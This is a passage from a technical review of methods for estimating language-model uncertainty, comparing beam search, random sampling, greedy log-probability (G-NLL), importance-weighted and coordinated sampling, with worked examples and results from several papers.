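The beam becomes more accurate than samples at five candidates, when it covers only 56% of the probability. With ten, its error is about a fifteenth of the typical sampling error.

With four candidates, the beam gives Sydney 42% instead of 20%, and Canberra 33% instead of 64%, because it omits most of Canberra's phrasings.

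The same beam of four gives a semantic entropy of 1.55 bits, compared with a true value of 1.43 and an average of 0.90 from four random samples. So at this size the beam estimates entropy better than sampling does, though it estimates Sydney's probability slightly worse. Its entropy is close partly by luck, since it ranks the wrong answer first and omits the empty reply.

### Limits on the true score

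Covered mass also bounds the true dissimilarity. The replies outside the beam have an average dissimilarity between 0 and 1, so the true score must lie between $m\,\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $m\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1 - m)$. Ten random samples can't guarantee such bounds, because any set of ten could be unusual.

Fadeeva and colleagues print the candidates for a few questions, so readers can calculate these limits. For example, they asked Gemma 3 4B what currency Cyprus uses. Its greedy answer was "Cyprus pound", which the euro replaced in 2008. All ten random samples named the euro, so the sampling estimate of dissimilarity was 0.976. The beam included "Cyprus pound" with a probability of 0.091 and gave an estimate of 0.800.

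The probabilities of the ten beam replies add up to 0.86, so the true score lies between 0.69 and 0.83. The sampling estimate was therefore too high by about 0.15 or more, while the beam estimate was off by no more than about 0.11. The samples were only mildly unlucky, since about a third of all sets of ten samples would miss the Cyprus pound at the probabilities listed.

For the question of who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films, the beam's replies cover only 0.40 of the probability, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.73. The beam estimate was 0.313 and the sampling estimate was 0.427, and these limits don't show which is closer.

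Many of the beam replies are also variants of a single answer. Five of the ten replies about Cyprus are "Euro", "euro", "Euros", "EURO" and "euros". The *Santa Clause* beam lists "Tim Allen" twice, presumably because two token sequences produced the same visible text.

### How well do beams predict wrong answers?

Fadeeva and colleagues tested their method on six question-answering datasets. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test recall of facts, CoQA and HotpotQA include a text to consult, and CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice. The researchers used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with ten candidates per question. In the main experiments, they scored the model's greedy answer.

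They evaluated each uncertainty score by its *prediction–rejection ratio* (PRR). To calculate it, they discard answers in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average quality of the answers that remain. A PRR of 0 means that the score does no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means that it does as well as discarding the worst answers first. The table shows the PRR of dissimilarity, averaged over the six datasets:

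| Model | Random samples | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.327 | 0.355 |

The beam did better on average for every model, though the difference for the base version of Qwen was negligible. It did better in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The largest loss was for the instruction-tuned Gemma on TriviaQA, where the PRR fell from 0.549 to 0.413. The beam also did worse for this model on WebQuestions, so the model's higher average comes from the other four datasets.

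The beam needed few candidates. On TriviaQA, its PRR levelled off at about five candidates, while the PRR of random samples rose more slowly and stayed lower. On ARC-Challenge, which has only a few possible answers, two candidates were enough. A beam of one is useless, however, because it contains only the greedy answer, and comparing that answer with itself gives a dissimilarity of about zero for every question.

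The beam's advantage also depended on answer length. Fadeeva and colleagues used the base version of Gemma and grouped the TriviaQA and CoQA questions by the length of the greedy answer. The beam did clearly better for short answers, but the difference was negligible from about seven tokens on. This fits the fall in the share of duplicates and in the covered mass as answers get longer. The researchers tested only short answers and left open whether the method works for longer text.

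Beams also appeared to improve semantic entropy, whose average PRR for the base version of Gemma rose from 0.401 to 0.472. But some of the improvement may come from a change in the formula, because the beam version weights each meaning by its probability, while the sampling version counts each meaning once.

### Predicting errors and describing the distribution

The PRR depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so a higher PRR doesn't necessarily mean that the beam describes the model more accurately. For example, halving every score would leave the PRR unchanged, even though a true dissimilarity of 0.80 would then appear as 0.40.

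Fadeeva and colleagues infer from the beam's better results that the averages inside and outside the beam usually differ only modestly. But the beam could also do better because it gives the same score every time. Random variation between samples disturbs the ranking of answers, whereas a bias that is similar for all questions does not. The beam could therefore have the larger error on most questions and still rank the answers better.

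One of the paper's tests shows that the two goals can conflict. On 500 TriviaQA questions, weighting the ten beam replies equally predicted the errors of the base version of Llama better than weighting them by the model's probabilities, with a PRR of 0.668 compared with 0.623. On CoQA the result was the reverse, with 0.470 for equal weights and 0.502 for probability weights.

A perfectly faithful score can also miss an error, because models are sometimes confident and wrong. In the *Santa Clause* example, the model answered Tim Allen, who plays Charlie's father. The correct answer, Eric Lloyd, came last in the beam with a probability of 0.004, so an accurate description of this model would give that answer very little weight.

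Malinin and Gales found a more extreme case when they gave English–German translation systems French or German sentences instead of English ones. The systems often copied these sentences confidently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary English input. Using overall uncertainty to detect unfamiliar input therefore gave an AUROC between 0.19 and 0.41, worse than chance, even though the low uncertainty correctly reflected how confidently the systems copied.

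Bouchekir, Faghih and Beyene (2025) also tested beams on error detection in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Beam Search Sampling and Semantic Consistency Analysis*. They grouped beam replies by meaning and combined the replies' probabilities with measures of similarity. Their method detected false answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an AUROC of 0.81 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A good AUROC doesn't establish their claim that the beam replies capture the model's "confidence distribution".

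Fadeeva and colleagues do not report a direct test, though one would be simple for short answers. A researcher could draw 2,500 samples per question to estimate the true dissimilarity with a typical error of at most 0.01, then measure how far each ten-candidate estimate is from that value. The samples outside the beam would also provide an estimate of $\mu_{\text{out}}$.

### Diverse beams and mixtures of beams and samples

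Since many beam replies are variants of the same answer, it might seem better to force the beam to be more varied. *Diverse beam search* does this by dividing the beam into groups and penalising each group for choosing the same tokens as earlier ones. Fadeeva and colleagues compared it with other ways of producing ten candidates, using 500 questions from each of two datasets and the base versions of two models. The ranges in the table cover the different settings they tried:

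| PRR of dissimilarity | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam | 0.771 | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.502 |
| Diverse beams | 0.753–0.770 | 0.493–0.547 | 0.591–0.631 | 0.395–0.466 |
| Random samples, temperature 1 | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.599 | 0.431 |
| Random samples, other temperatures, reweighted | 0.680–0.734 | 0.372–0.468 | 0.555–0.610 | 0.304–0.451 |
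| Beam and random samples combined | 0.757–0.784 | 0.503–0.551 | 0.597–0.655 | 0.386–0.519 |

Diverse beams did worse than ordinary ones in nearly every case. They are also likely to be less faithful, because no set of ten replies can cover more probability than the ten most probable. If the four diverse candidates in the Canberra example were "Sydney", "Melbourne", one phrasing of "Canberra" and the empty reply, they would include every possible answer but leave out the other phrasings of "Canberra", which carry the rest of its probability. Canberra's share would be only 18%, compared with 33% in the ordinary beam of four and 64% in the full distribution.

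Samples drawn at temperatures other than 1 also need weights, because they come from an altered distribution. The weights Fadeeva and colleagues used would be exact if the temperature applied to complete replies, but it applies to each token separately, so the weights are approximate.

A beam's main weakness is that it gives no information about the replies it omits, and adding random samples addresses this. The combined method takes a few replies from beam search and gives each its exact probability. It then draws the remaining candidates at random from outside the beam and divides the leftover probability equally among them. If these draws follow the model's probabilities, the overall estimate is unbiased, because the beam's part is exact and the samples give an unbiased estimate of $\mu_{\text{out}}$.

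In the Canberra example, the top three replies cover 0.40 of the probability, and Sydney accounts for half of that. Any reply drawn from outside the beam differs from "Sydney", so a single draw gives the exact value, 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.80. The ordinary beam of four gives 0.58. A single draw would not usually be exact, because replies outside the beam can vary in how similar they are to the answer.

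Despite this advantage, the combination did not consistently predict errors better than an ordinary beam. It had the highest PRR in three of the four columns, but only with the best of nine ways to divide the ten candidates, and the best division varied. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary weighted beam as a default. That default is reasonable for flagging wrong answers, but the combination has stronger theoretical support for estimating the model's own probabilities when the beam leaves out a substantial share of the distribution.

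## Can the probability of one output measure a model's uncertainty?

Aichberger and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty can be measured from one output, whereas methods that use beams or random samples need several. They treat a model as more uncertain when its most probable reply, the mode, has a lower probability. They approximate the mode with greedy decoding and take the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, a score they call *G-NLL* (greedy negative log-likelihood). If greedy decoding returns "David Fincher" with a probability of 0.684, as in the earlier example, the score is −ln 0.684 = 0.38.

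The LM-Polygraph software toolkit had already included this score as a baseline, under the name *maximum sequence probability*. Aichberger and colleagues added a theoretical justification for it.

### Two scoring rules

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a probability forecast based on the outcome. The rule is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities. Every proper rule provides a measure of uncertainty, which is the expected penalty when outcomes occur with the forecast probabilities.

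Under the *logarithmic rule*, the penalty is $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the reply $y$ that occurs, and the average penalty is the entropy. Under the *zero-one rule*, the penalty is 0 if the most probable reply occurs and 1 if any other does. The average penalty is then

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x),$$

which depends only on the probability of the mode. In the Canberra example, the entropy of the output distribution is 3.35 bits and the zero-one uncertainty is 0.80. The negative logarithm of the mode's probability, also called the *min-entropy*, is 2.32 bits. It can never exceed the entropy.

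The logarithmic rule is *strictly* proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the lowest expected penalty. The zero-one rule is not strictly proper, so a forecast that gave "Sydney" a probability of 99% would get the same expected penalty as one that gave it the true 20%, because both put "Sydney" first. The zero-one rule is a legitimate way to define uncertainty, but it ignores almost everything about the distribution that a faithful candidate set should preserve.

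### How many samples does each measure need?

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the mode's probability is easier to estimate than the entropy. Estimating it from random samples requires only one reply whose probability is close to the mode's. If such replies have a combined probability of $P$, then $\ln(1/\delta)/P$ draws are enough to find one with probability $1-\delta$. The number of draws that guarantees an entropy estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true value grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

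For the Canberra example, their formulas give 15 draws for estimating the mode's log-probability and 478 for estimating the entropy, both to within 0.1 (in natural logarithms) with 95% confidence. The 478 is a worst-case guarantee, and an ordinary normal approximation suggests that about 64 draws would be enough.

The advantage disappears when the distribution is spread out. If the mode has a probability of 0.0005 and no other reply comes close, the same formula requires about 6,000 draws. Greedy decoding avoids random draws, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so it isn't guaranteed to find a reply close to the mode.

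To test greedy decoding, the researchers simulated 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token sequences with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. There were only 160,000 possible sequences, few enough to calculate the true values. Greedy decoding usually estimated the mode's probability accurately, while entropy estimates varied widely even with several samples. But every sequence had the same length, so the simulation excluded empty outputs, which are the main problem with the modes of real models.

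### Results on question answering

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on trivia questions (TriviaQA), elementary maths problems (SVAMP) and questions people typed into Google (NQ-Open). The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. They answered each question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. The researchers compared G-NLL with versions of entropy and semantic entropy estimated from ten samples, at whichever of three temperatures worked best on separate questions.

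The researchers compared how well the measures separated wrong answers from right ones. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best rival averaged 0.707. This was *discrete semantic entropy*, which counts how many samples express each meaning and ignores their probabilities. G-NLL beat every rival in 13 of 18 settings:

| Answers and marking method | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy | Models for which G-NLL came first |
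|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, marked by word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 | 5 of 6 |
| Short phrases, marked by a language model | 0.719 | 0.709 | 5 of 6 |
| Full sentences, marked by a language model | 0.617 | 0.606 | 3 of 6 |

G-NLL is clearly efficient, since it matches or beats methods that use ten samples and needs no extra computation. But it has an advantage in this test, because the researchers graded the greedy answer and G-NLL measures the probability of that same answer, whereas entropy describes the whole distribution.

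### Does the score depend on missing the mode?

G-NLL may work partly because greedy decoding misses the true mode. In theory, a better search should improve G-NLL by bringing the score closer to the true mode's probability, but the true mode is often an empty reply. The probability of an empty reply reflects how likely the model is to stop immediately, which has little to do with its uncertainty about the answer. This explanation is an inference from research on empty modes, and Aichberger and colleagues did not test it with exact search.

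The problem is unlikely to affect short factual answers. In LLaMA-7B, an empty reply had an average probability of 1 in 9,000, far below that of a typical short answer the model is fairly sure of. But if each token in a 30-token sentence has a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 1 in 44,000, so an empty reply could easily be more probable.

Aichberger and colleagues did try beam search. On TriviaQA, they found that beam search gave slightly better scores than greedy decoding, and that both did better than a single random sample. They also repeated the main experiment with a beam of 5. The averages over the six models differ by answer type:

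| Average AUROC | Greedy answer | Answer from a beam of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, output probability | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| Short phrases, discrete semantic entropy | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| Full sentences, output probability | 0.617 | 0.572 |
| Full sentences, discrete semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.583 |

For full sentences, the better search (beam search) made the output-probability score worse for all six models, and the score fell behind discrete semantic entropy. Part of the drop occurred because beam search also changed which answers the researchers marked. That presumably explains why semantic entropy fell too, by 0.023. The output-probability score fell by 0.045, about twice as much.

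This pattern fits the inference but is weak evidence for it. Beam search with a beam size of 5 would rarely return an empty reply, so the drop probably comes from high-probability sentences that are atypical in some way other than being empty.

### One wording or one meaning

Even a perfect search would not solve the problem that one meaning can be worded in many ways. In the Canberra example, the mode has a probability of 0.20, while the eight phrasings of "Canberra" have a combined probability of 0.64. If those eight phrasings were eight different cities, each still with a probability of 0.08, the model would be far less certain about the capital. Its semantic entropy would rise from 1.43 to 3.35 bits, but the mode's probability would still be 0.20, so G-NLL would not change.

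Aichberger and colleagues describe a version that can. It is called the *maximum cluster probability* and applies the zero-one rule to meanings. Its value is 0.64 for the original model and 0.20 for the altered one. They left it for future work because estimating it takes several samples, which removes the advantage of using a single output. Self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is already a rough estimate of it.

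A full sentence has a lower probability than a short phrase even when the model is equally sure of the fact, so researchers can't treat the score as a degree of confidence and compare it with a stated "64%". Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens to correct for length lowered the AUROC in all 18 settings. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the influence of the few improbable tokens, which carry most of the information about uncertainty.

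### Other decoding methods

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine deterministic decoding methods on trivia questions, summarisation, German–English translation and programming. For each output, they used the negative log-probability as the uncertainty score and measured how well it predicted quality, using the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) from the previous section. The table shows averages over seven combinations of task and quality measure:

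| Decoding method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B, RLHF | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.305 |
| Contrastive search | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.314 |
| Beam search | 0.235 | 0.140 | 0.265 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.159 | 0.128 | 0.239 |
| DoLa | 0.234 | 0.197 | 0.308 |

*Contrastive search* penalises tokens that are too similar to earlier ones, which reduces repetition. *DoLa* adjusts the probabilities by comparing the model's final layer with an earlier one, in order to make answers more factual. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty scores on average. Its lead over greedy decoding is small, and for Llama 2 there is none. (The paper prints different averages for Llama 2, but they don't match its individual results, which the table uses.)

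The poor results for beam search are doubtful further evidence that a better search makes the score a worse measure of uncertainty, because at least some of the scores came from values that the decoder had altered. The average negative log-probability of Llama 3's summaries was 9 with greedy decoding and 352 with beam search, although a search for more probable outputs should lower this number. For another method, SLED, the averages were below −1,000, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability. A fairer comparison would generate text with each method and then score all of it with the model's original probabilities.

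Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, also affected the results. Beam search gave the better scores in more cases for a version of Llama 3 8B without RLHF than for the version with it. RLHF tended to improve the scores for translation and worsen them for trivia.

### How reliable are the comparisons?

Calculating an AUROC requires marking each answer right or wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% relied on software to mark answers. Only 23% of those papers checked the software against human judgement.

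Random marking errors do limited harm. If software flips 10% of the marks at random, and right and wrong answers are equally common, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 in the same way, so the ranking of methods doesn't change.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that marking errors are more serious when they correlate with the uncertainty score. Their main example is answer length. Longer answers have lower probabilities, and marking by word overlap also penalises them, because their extra words don't appear in a short reference answer. A long but correct answer is then marked wrong, and the probability score is counted as having detected an error. When they marked answers by word overlap, length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty. When they used language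 models to mark the answers, length came last. Of the marking methods, language models also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

This bias may have helped G-NLL in its original test. On short phrases, it beat discrete semantic entropy by 0.019 when answers were marked by word overlap, but by only 0.010 when a language model was the judge.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of marking method can inflate a measure's results. Three of its four authors also wrote the G-NLL paper. When marks were averaged over several language-model judges, G-NLL was among the three best of 14 measures in 37.5% of the question-answering tests. With the most favourable marking method, this rose to 68.8%. Length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three in 56.2% of tests with the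 averaged judges, so G-NLL's earlier lead over it did not hold in these tests.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several judges and adding tasks that software can check exactly, such as programs with unit tests. G-NLL did well on their programming task. But in experiments by Hashimoto and colleagues, the probability of a greedily decoded program predicted its correctness worse than chance for all three models in the table, though this result comes from only 164 problems.

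Longer responses can also be more likely to contain errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on three older open models. In one dataset, where people labeled claims that a supplied text doesn't support, Llama 2 13B made such claims in 27% of its shortest fifth of responses and 85% of its longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, output probability still predicted errors for Mistral 7B, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75, but was near or below chance for both Llama models. Across all tests, output probability had one of the highest average AUROCs, but its rank varied widely between models and datasets.

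Ilia and Aziz used human rather than automatic marking for four models' greedy answers to 300 questions. They compared seven measures in 12 combinations of model and question type. The probability of the output came first in only one combination, and its length-normalised version in two. The model's stated confidence, its estimate of whether its answer was true, and agreement with ten samples each came first in three. The entropy of the output distribution came last in nine. With only 100 questions per combination, the order of the leading measures could easily change, but entropy's poor results are harder to attribute to chance.

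## Can candidates be distinct without biasing the estimate?

Random samples often repeat the same replies. Beam search avoids repeats, but its estimates are biased because they leave out every reply the search doesn't return. Several methods try to reduce repetition without this bias. Some sample from a deliberately altered distribution and weight the samples to correct for the change. Others keep the distribution of each draw the same but coordinate the draws so that they overlap less.

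### Importance weighting

Suppose a sampler draws reply $y$ with probability $q(y)$ instead of the model's own probability $p(y)$. Importance weighting multiplies each draw by

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

so replies that the sampler draws too often count for less, and replies that it draws too rarely count for more. The average of $w(y)f(y)$ over the draws is an unbiased estimate of the model's average of $f$, as long as the sampler can produce every reply that the model can.

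Suppose a sampler gives each of the four answers in the Canberra example a probability of 0.25. Each phrasing of "Canberra" then has a probability of 0.03125 instead of 0.08, so its weight is 2.56.

| Answer | True probability | Weight | Typical error, 10 weighted draws | Typical error, 10 ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.64 | 2.56 | 35 points | 15 points |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.80 | 11 points | 13 points |
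| Melbourne | 0.12 | 0.48 | 7 points | 10 points |
| (empty reply) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2 points | 6 points |

The weighted draws give better estimates for the rarer answers but a much worse one for the most common answer, so more variety in the candidates doesn't improve every estimate.

A few large weights can ruin the estimate. Suppose the sampler gives Canberra a probability of only 2% and divides the other 98% among the remaining replies in their usual proportions. Each Canberra reply then has a weight of 32. Ten draws have an 82% chance of containing no Canberra replies, which gives an estimate of 0. If they contain exactly one, the estimate is 3.2, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate's expected value is still exactly 0.64.

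Researchers usually *normalise* the weights, dividing each by their sum so that the estimated probabilities add up to 1. This prevents impossible values but introduces bias. With a single draw, the normalised weight is always 1, so the weighting has no effect. With ten draws from the even sampler, normalising cuts the typical error for Canberra from 35 to about 22 points, but lowers the average estimate from 0.64 to 0.59. With the sampler that avoids Canberra, the average estimate drops to about 0.17. This bias shrinks with more draws. *Clipping*, which caps the weights, causes a bias that more draws don't remove if the cap stays the same. A cap of 5 would lower the average unnormalised estimate for Canberra to 0.10.

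A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many ordinary samples the weighted draws are equivalent to. One Canberra among ten draws from the sampler that avoids it gives an effective sample size of 1.2, a clear warning. But the diagnostic can't detect a large weight that hasn't been drawn. If none of the ten draws is Canberra, their weights are all equal and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum possible.

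### Stochastic beam search

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) turns beam search into a random sampler that never returns the same token sequence twice. The sampler adds random noise to each reply's log-probability and keeps the $k$ replies with the highest totals. The noise, $-\log(-\log U)$ for a uniform random number $U$ between 0 and 1, follows the *Gumbel distribution*.

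With this kind of noise, a reply's chance of having the highest total is exactly its probability, so "Sydney" comes first 20% of the time. When it does, each other reply's chance of coming second is its probability divided by the remaining 0.80, which for "Melbourne" is 0.12/0.80, or 15%. Taking replies in order of their totals is therefore equivalent to *sampling without replacement*, which means drawing a reply, removing it, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and drawing again.

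Nobody can add noise to every possible reply, so the algorithm works on partial replies:

1. Start with an empty reply and give it a score.
2. Extend each partial reply with every possible token, and add Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each extension.
3. Adjust the extensions' scores so that the highest equals the score of the partial reply they came from.
4. Keep the $k$ extensions with the highest scores, and repeat until all the replies are complete.

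Because of the third step, a partial reply's score always equals the highest score of any complete reply that begins with it. If $k$ other partial replies score higher, each leads to at least one complete reply that also scores higher, so the search can safely drop this one. If the search drew fresh noise at every step without this adjustment, an unlikely opening would need high noise again at each token, and the search would return it less often than it should.

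The kept replies still need weights, because a probable reply is more likely to be in the set. The lowest of the $k$ scores serves as a threshold $\kappa$, and that reply drops out of the estimate. Each of the others gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{1 - \exp\left(-p(y)\,e^{-\kappa}\right)},$$

where the denominator is the chance that a reply with that probability would score above the threshold. Here is one possible result for the Canberra example with $k = 4$:

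| Reply | Log-probability | Noise | Score | Chance of inclusion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, one phrasing | −2.53 | 1.60 | −0.93 | 25% | 0.31 |
| Sydney | −1.61 | 0.50 | −1.11 | 52% | 0.38 |
| Canberra, another phrasing | −2.53 | 1.30 | −1.23 | 25% | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | −2.12 | 0.82 | −1.30 | (threshold) | (none) |

The estimate for Canberra is 0.63, close to the true 0.64. Weighting the same three replies by probability alone, as in an ordinary beam, would give 0.44. This set was fairly lucky, since many other sets would miss Canberra's share by more.

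Kool and colleagues prove that the estimate with these weights is unbiased, but they found its variance was high in practice, so they preferred normalised weights. The normalised estimate is biased but consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the set grows. They tested it on three sentences from an English–French translation system, estimating the average BLEU score and the entropy of the output distribution. At temperatures below 0.5, it varied much less than ordinary sampling, without visible bias. At 0.5, the two methods did about equally well.

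They didn't test a temperature of 1, because the translations were too poor. At that temperature, requiring distinct candidates probably helps most with short factual answers, since sampling rarely produces the same long output twice.

Stochastic beam search needs about as many runs of the model as drawing $k$ ordinary samples, but it is harder to spread over many machines because it has to compare all the partial replies after every token. Discarding repeated samples is simpler, but it can take many draws when a few replies hold most of the probability, and it still requires suitable weights. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar problem in choosing test questions for a model. An improvised switch to sampling without replacement let the weights grow without limit and made the confidence intervals unreliable, with little gain in accuracy.

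### Diversity-steered sampling

Stochastic beam search prevents repeated strings but not repeated meanings, so it can return eight phrasings of "Canberra". Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, generate replies one after another and steer each away from the meanings of the earlier ones. For each possible next token, their method adjusts the log-probability:

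$$\log \tilde q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s).$$

Here $S$ is the set of earlier replies, and $E$ measures how similar the unfinished reply is to one of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then rescales the results into probabilities. If $\lambda$ were 2 and the similarity were 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney", the odds of Canberra relative to Sydney would fall to about a fifth of their original value. In the method itself, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises when a reply becomes too similar to an earlier one.

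The similarity score comes from a small language model that predicts whether one text implies another. Such models normally compare complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained theirs further on sentences cut off at random points. They use the original version to group the finished replies by meaning.

Each finished reply gets the importance weight $p/q$, and the normalised weights of replies with the same meaning add up to the estimated probability of that answer. The weights stay valid even though the sampler changes after every reply, provided each weight uses the probabilities from when that reply was generated. But a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so long replies can easily have extreme weights. If each ratio is 1.1, a 100-token reply has a weight of nearly 14,000.

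To reduce the variance, the paper adds *control variates*. This technique uses a second quantity that has a known true average and tends to rise and fall with the one being estimated. If the second quantity's sample average is above its true average, the estimate of the first is probably too high as well, so the researcher lowers it.

The paper's formula can't do this. It uses the replies' negative log-probabilities as the second quantity, but subtracts their weighted average in the sample instead of their true average. Weighted deviations from a sample's own weighted average always add up to zero, so the correction is zero. The true average is the entropy of the output distribution, which is unknown. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the control variates contributed nothing to the results.

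The experiments used 16 replies per question and tested how well semantic entropy detected wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3 8B-Instruct. SDLG is an earlier method that replaces influential words in a finished reply to change its meaning.

| Questions | Ordinary samples | SDLG | Diversity-steered samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
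| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Across four models, diversity-steered sampling beat ordinary sampling in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and it came first or tied for first in 12. However, some of the differences are small compared with the variation between subsets of questions, and the researchers graded answers by word overlap. The AUROC also measures ranking, not the accuracy of the entropy estimates.

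The effective sample size stayed above 40% of the number of replies, so by this measure 16 steered replies were equivalent to at least six ordinary ones. This is reassuring, but the measure has the limitation described above.

In one example from the paper, Llama was asked for one way to measure the Hubble constant. Its eight ordinary answers covered two methods. Eight steered answers added a third method, based on the cosmic microwave background, but four of the eight were nonsense, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". The weights should make such replies count for little, since the model rarely produces them without steering. Counting the different meanings without weights would greatly overstate the model's uncertainty.

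### Coordinated samples that need no weights

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no weights. The method lays all possible replies side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, so a random point on the line gives an ordinary sample. It picks one point at random and places the others at equal intervals after it, wrapping around at the end of the line. Each point alone is still equally likely to fall anywhere, so every reply is an exact sample from the model and plain averages are unbiased.

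If the phrasings of "Canberra" lie next to each other, ten points spaced 0.1 apart always land on Canberra six or seven times and on Sydney exactly twice. The typical error in the estimate for Canberra drops from 15 percentage points to 5. Some replies still repeat, but the average number of different replies rises from 6.5 to 8.8.

In translation and summarisation, Vilnis and colleagues found that arithmetic sampling with about 16 samples halved the typical random error in estimated quality scores. Independent sampling would need four times as many samples to halve the error. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on four sets of reasoning problems. These methods needed 25–47% fewer samples than independent sampling for the same chance of at least one correct answer.

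The benefit depends on the order of the replies along the line. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) rearranged the vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings are neighbours. In one example, the first tokens of three answers about holidays changed from "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween" to "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother". On questions with many acceptable answers, arithmetic sampling covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the human answers than independent sampling, but the new order added at most 0.33 points to that gain. Reordering probably helps less when replies with the same meaning start differently, as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" do.

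Coordinated samples also invalidate formulas that assume independence, including the usual error estimate $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and the Good–Turing correction for unseen answers. If a model had ten answers with a probability of 0.1 each, ten evenly spaced points would find every answer exactly once. Good–Turing would estimate the missing probability at 100%, when it is zero. For the same reason, Li and colleagues had to develop a new estimator for their success measure.

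### More diverse sets from 2026

Other recent methods produce more varied sets but don't aim to estimate the model's own distribution. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) uses models that fill in the tokens of a reply in any order. Its method generates ten replies together and penalises a token if other replies already have it in the same position. With no randomness, the most common answer was correct for 80.4% of elementary maths problems, compared with 77.1% for ordinary sampling and voting. The method has no weights to undo the penalty, so the share of replies that give an answer no longer estimates the model's probability for it.

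*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) draws a large pool of replies, weights them towards a target distribution and selects a set of high-probability replies with different meanings. For open-ended text, it selected ten replies from pools of 400. When the target was a sharpened or flattened version of the model's distribution, most pools had an effective sample size below ten. Importance weights can therefore fail even with hundreds of candidates if the replies are long.

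### Which methods remain unbiased in practice?

| Method | Averages in theory | Averages as usually calculated | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Unbiased | Unbiased | Text only, at known settings |
| Arithmetic sampling | Unbiased | Unbiased | Token probabilities and control of the sampler |
| Stochastic beam search | Unbiased | Biased but consistent, because of normalised weights | Token probabilities and control of the sampler |
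| Diversity-steered sampling | Unbiased if the sampler can still produce every reply | Biased, because of normalised weights | Token probabilities and control of the sampler |

*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) explains that estimates of semantic entropy remain biased even with the unbiased methods, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is generally biased.

For a researcher with full access to a model, arithmetic sampling is the safest choice for estimating averages because it doesn't rely on weights that could be inaccurate. Stochastic beam search may suit short answers with many duplicates. Diversity-steered sampling is better for finding rare meanings, but a researcher who uses it to estimate how probable those meanings are should check the result against a large set of ordinary samples.

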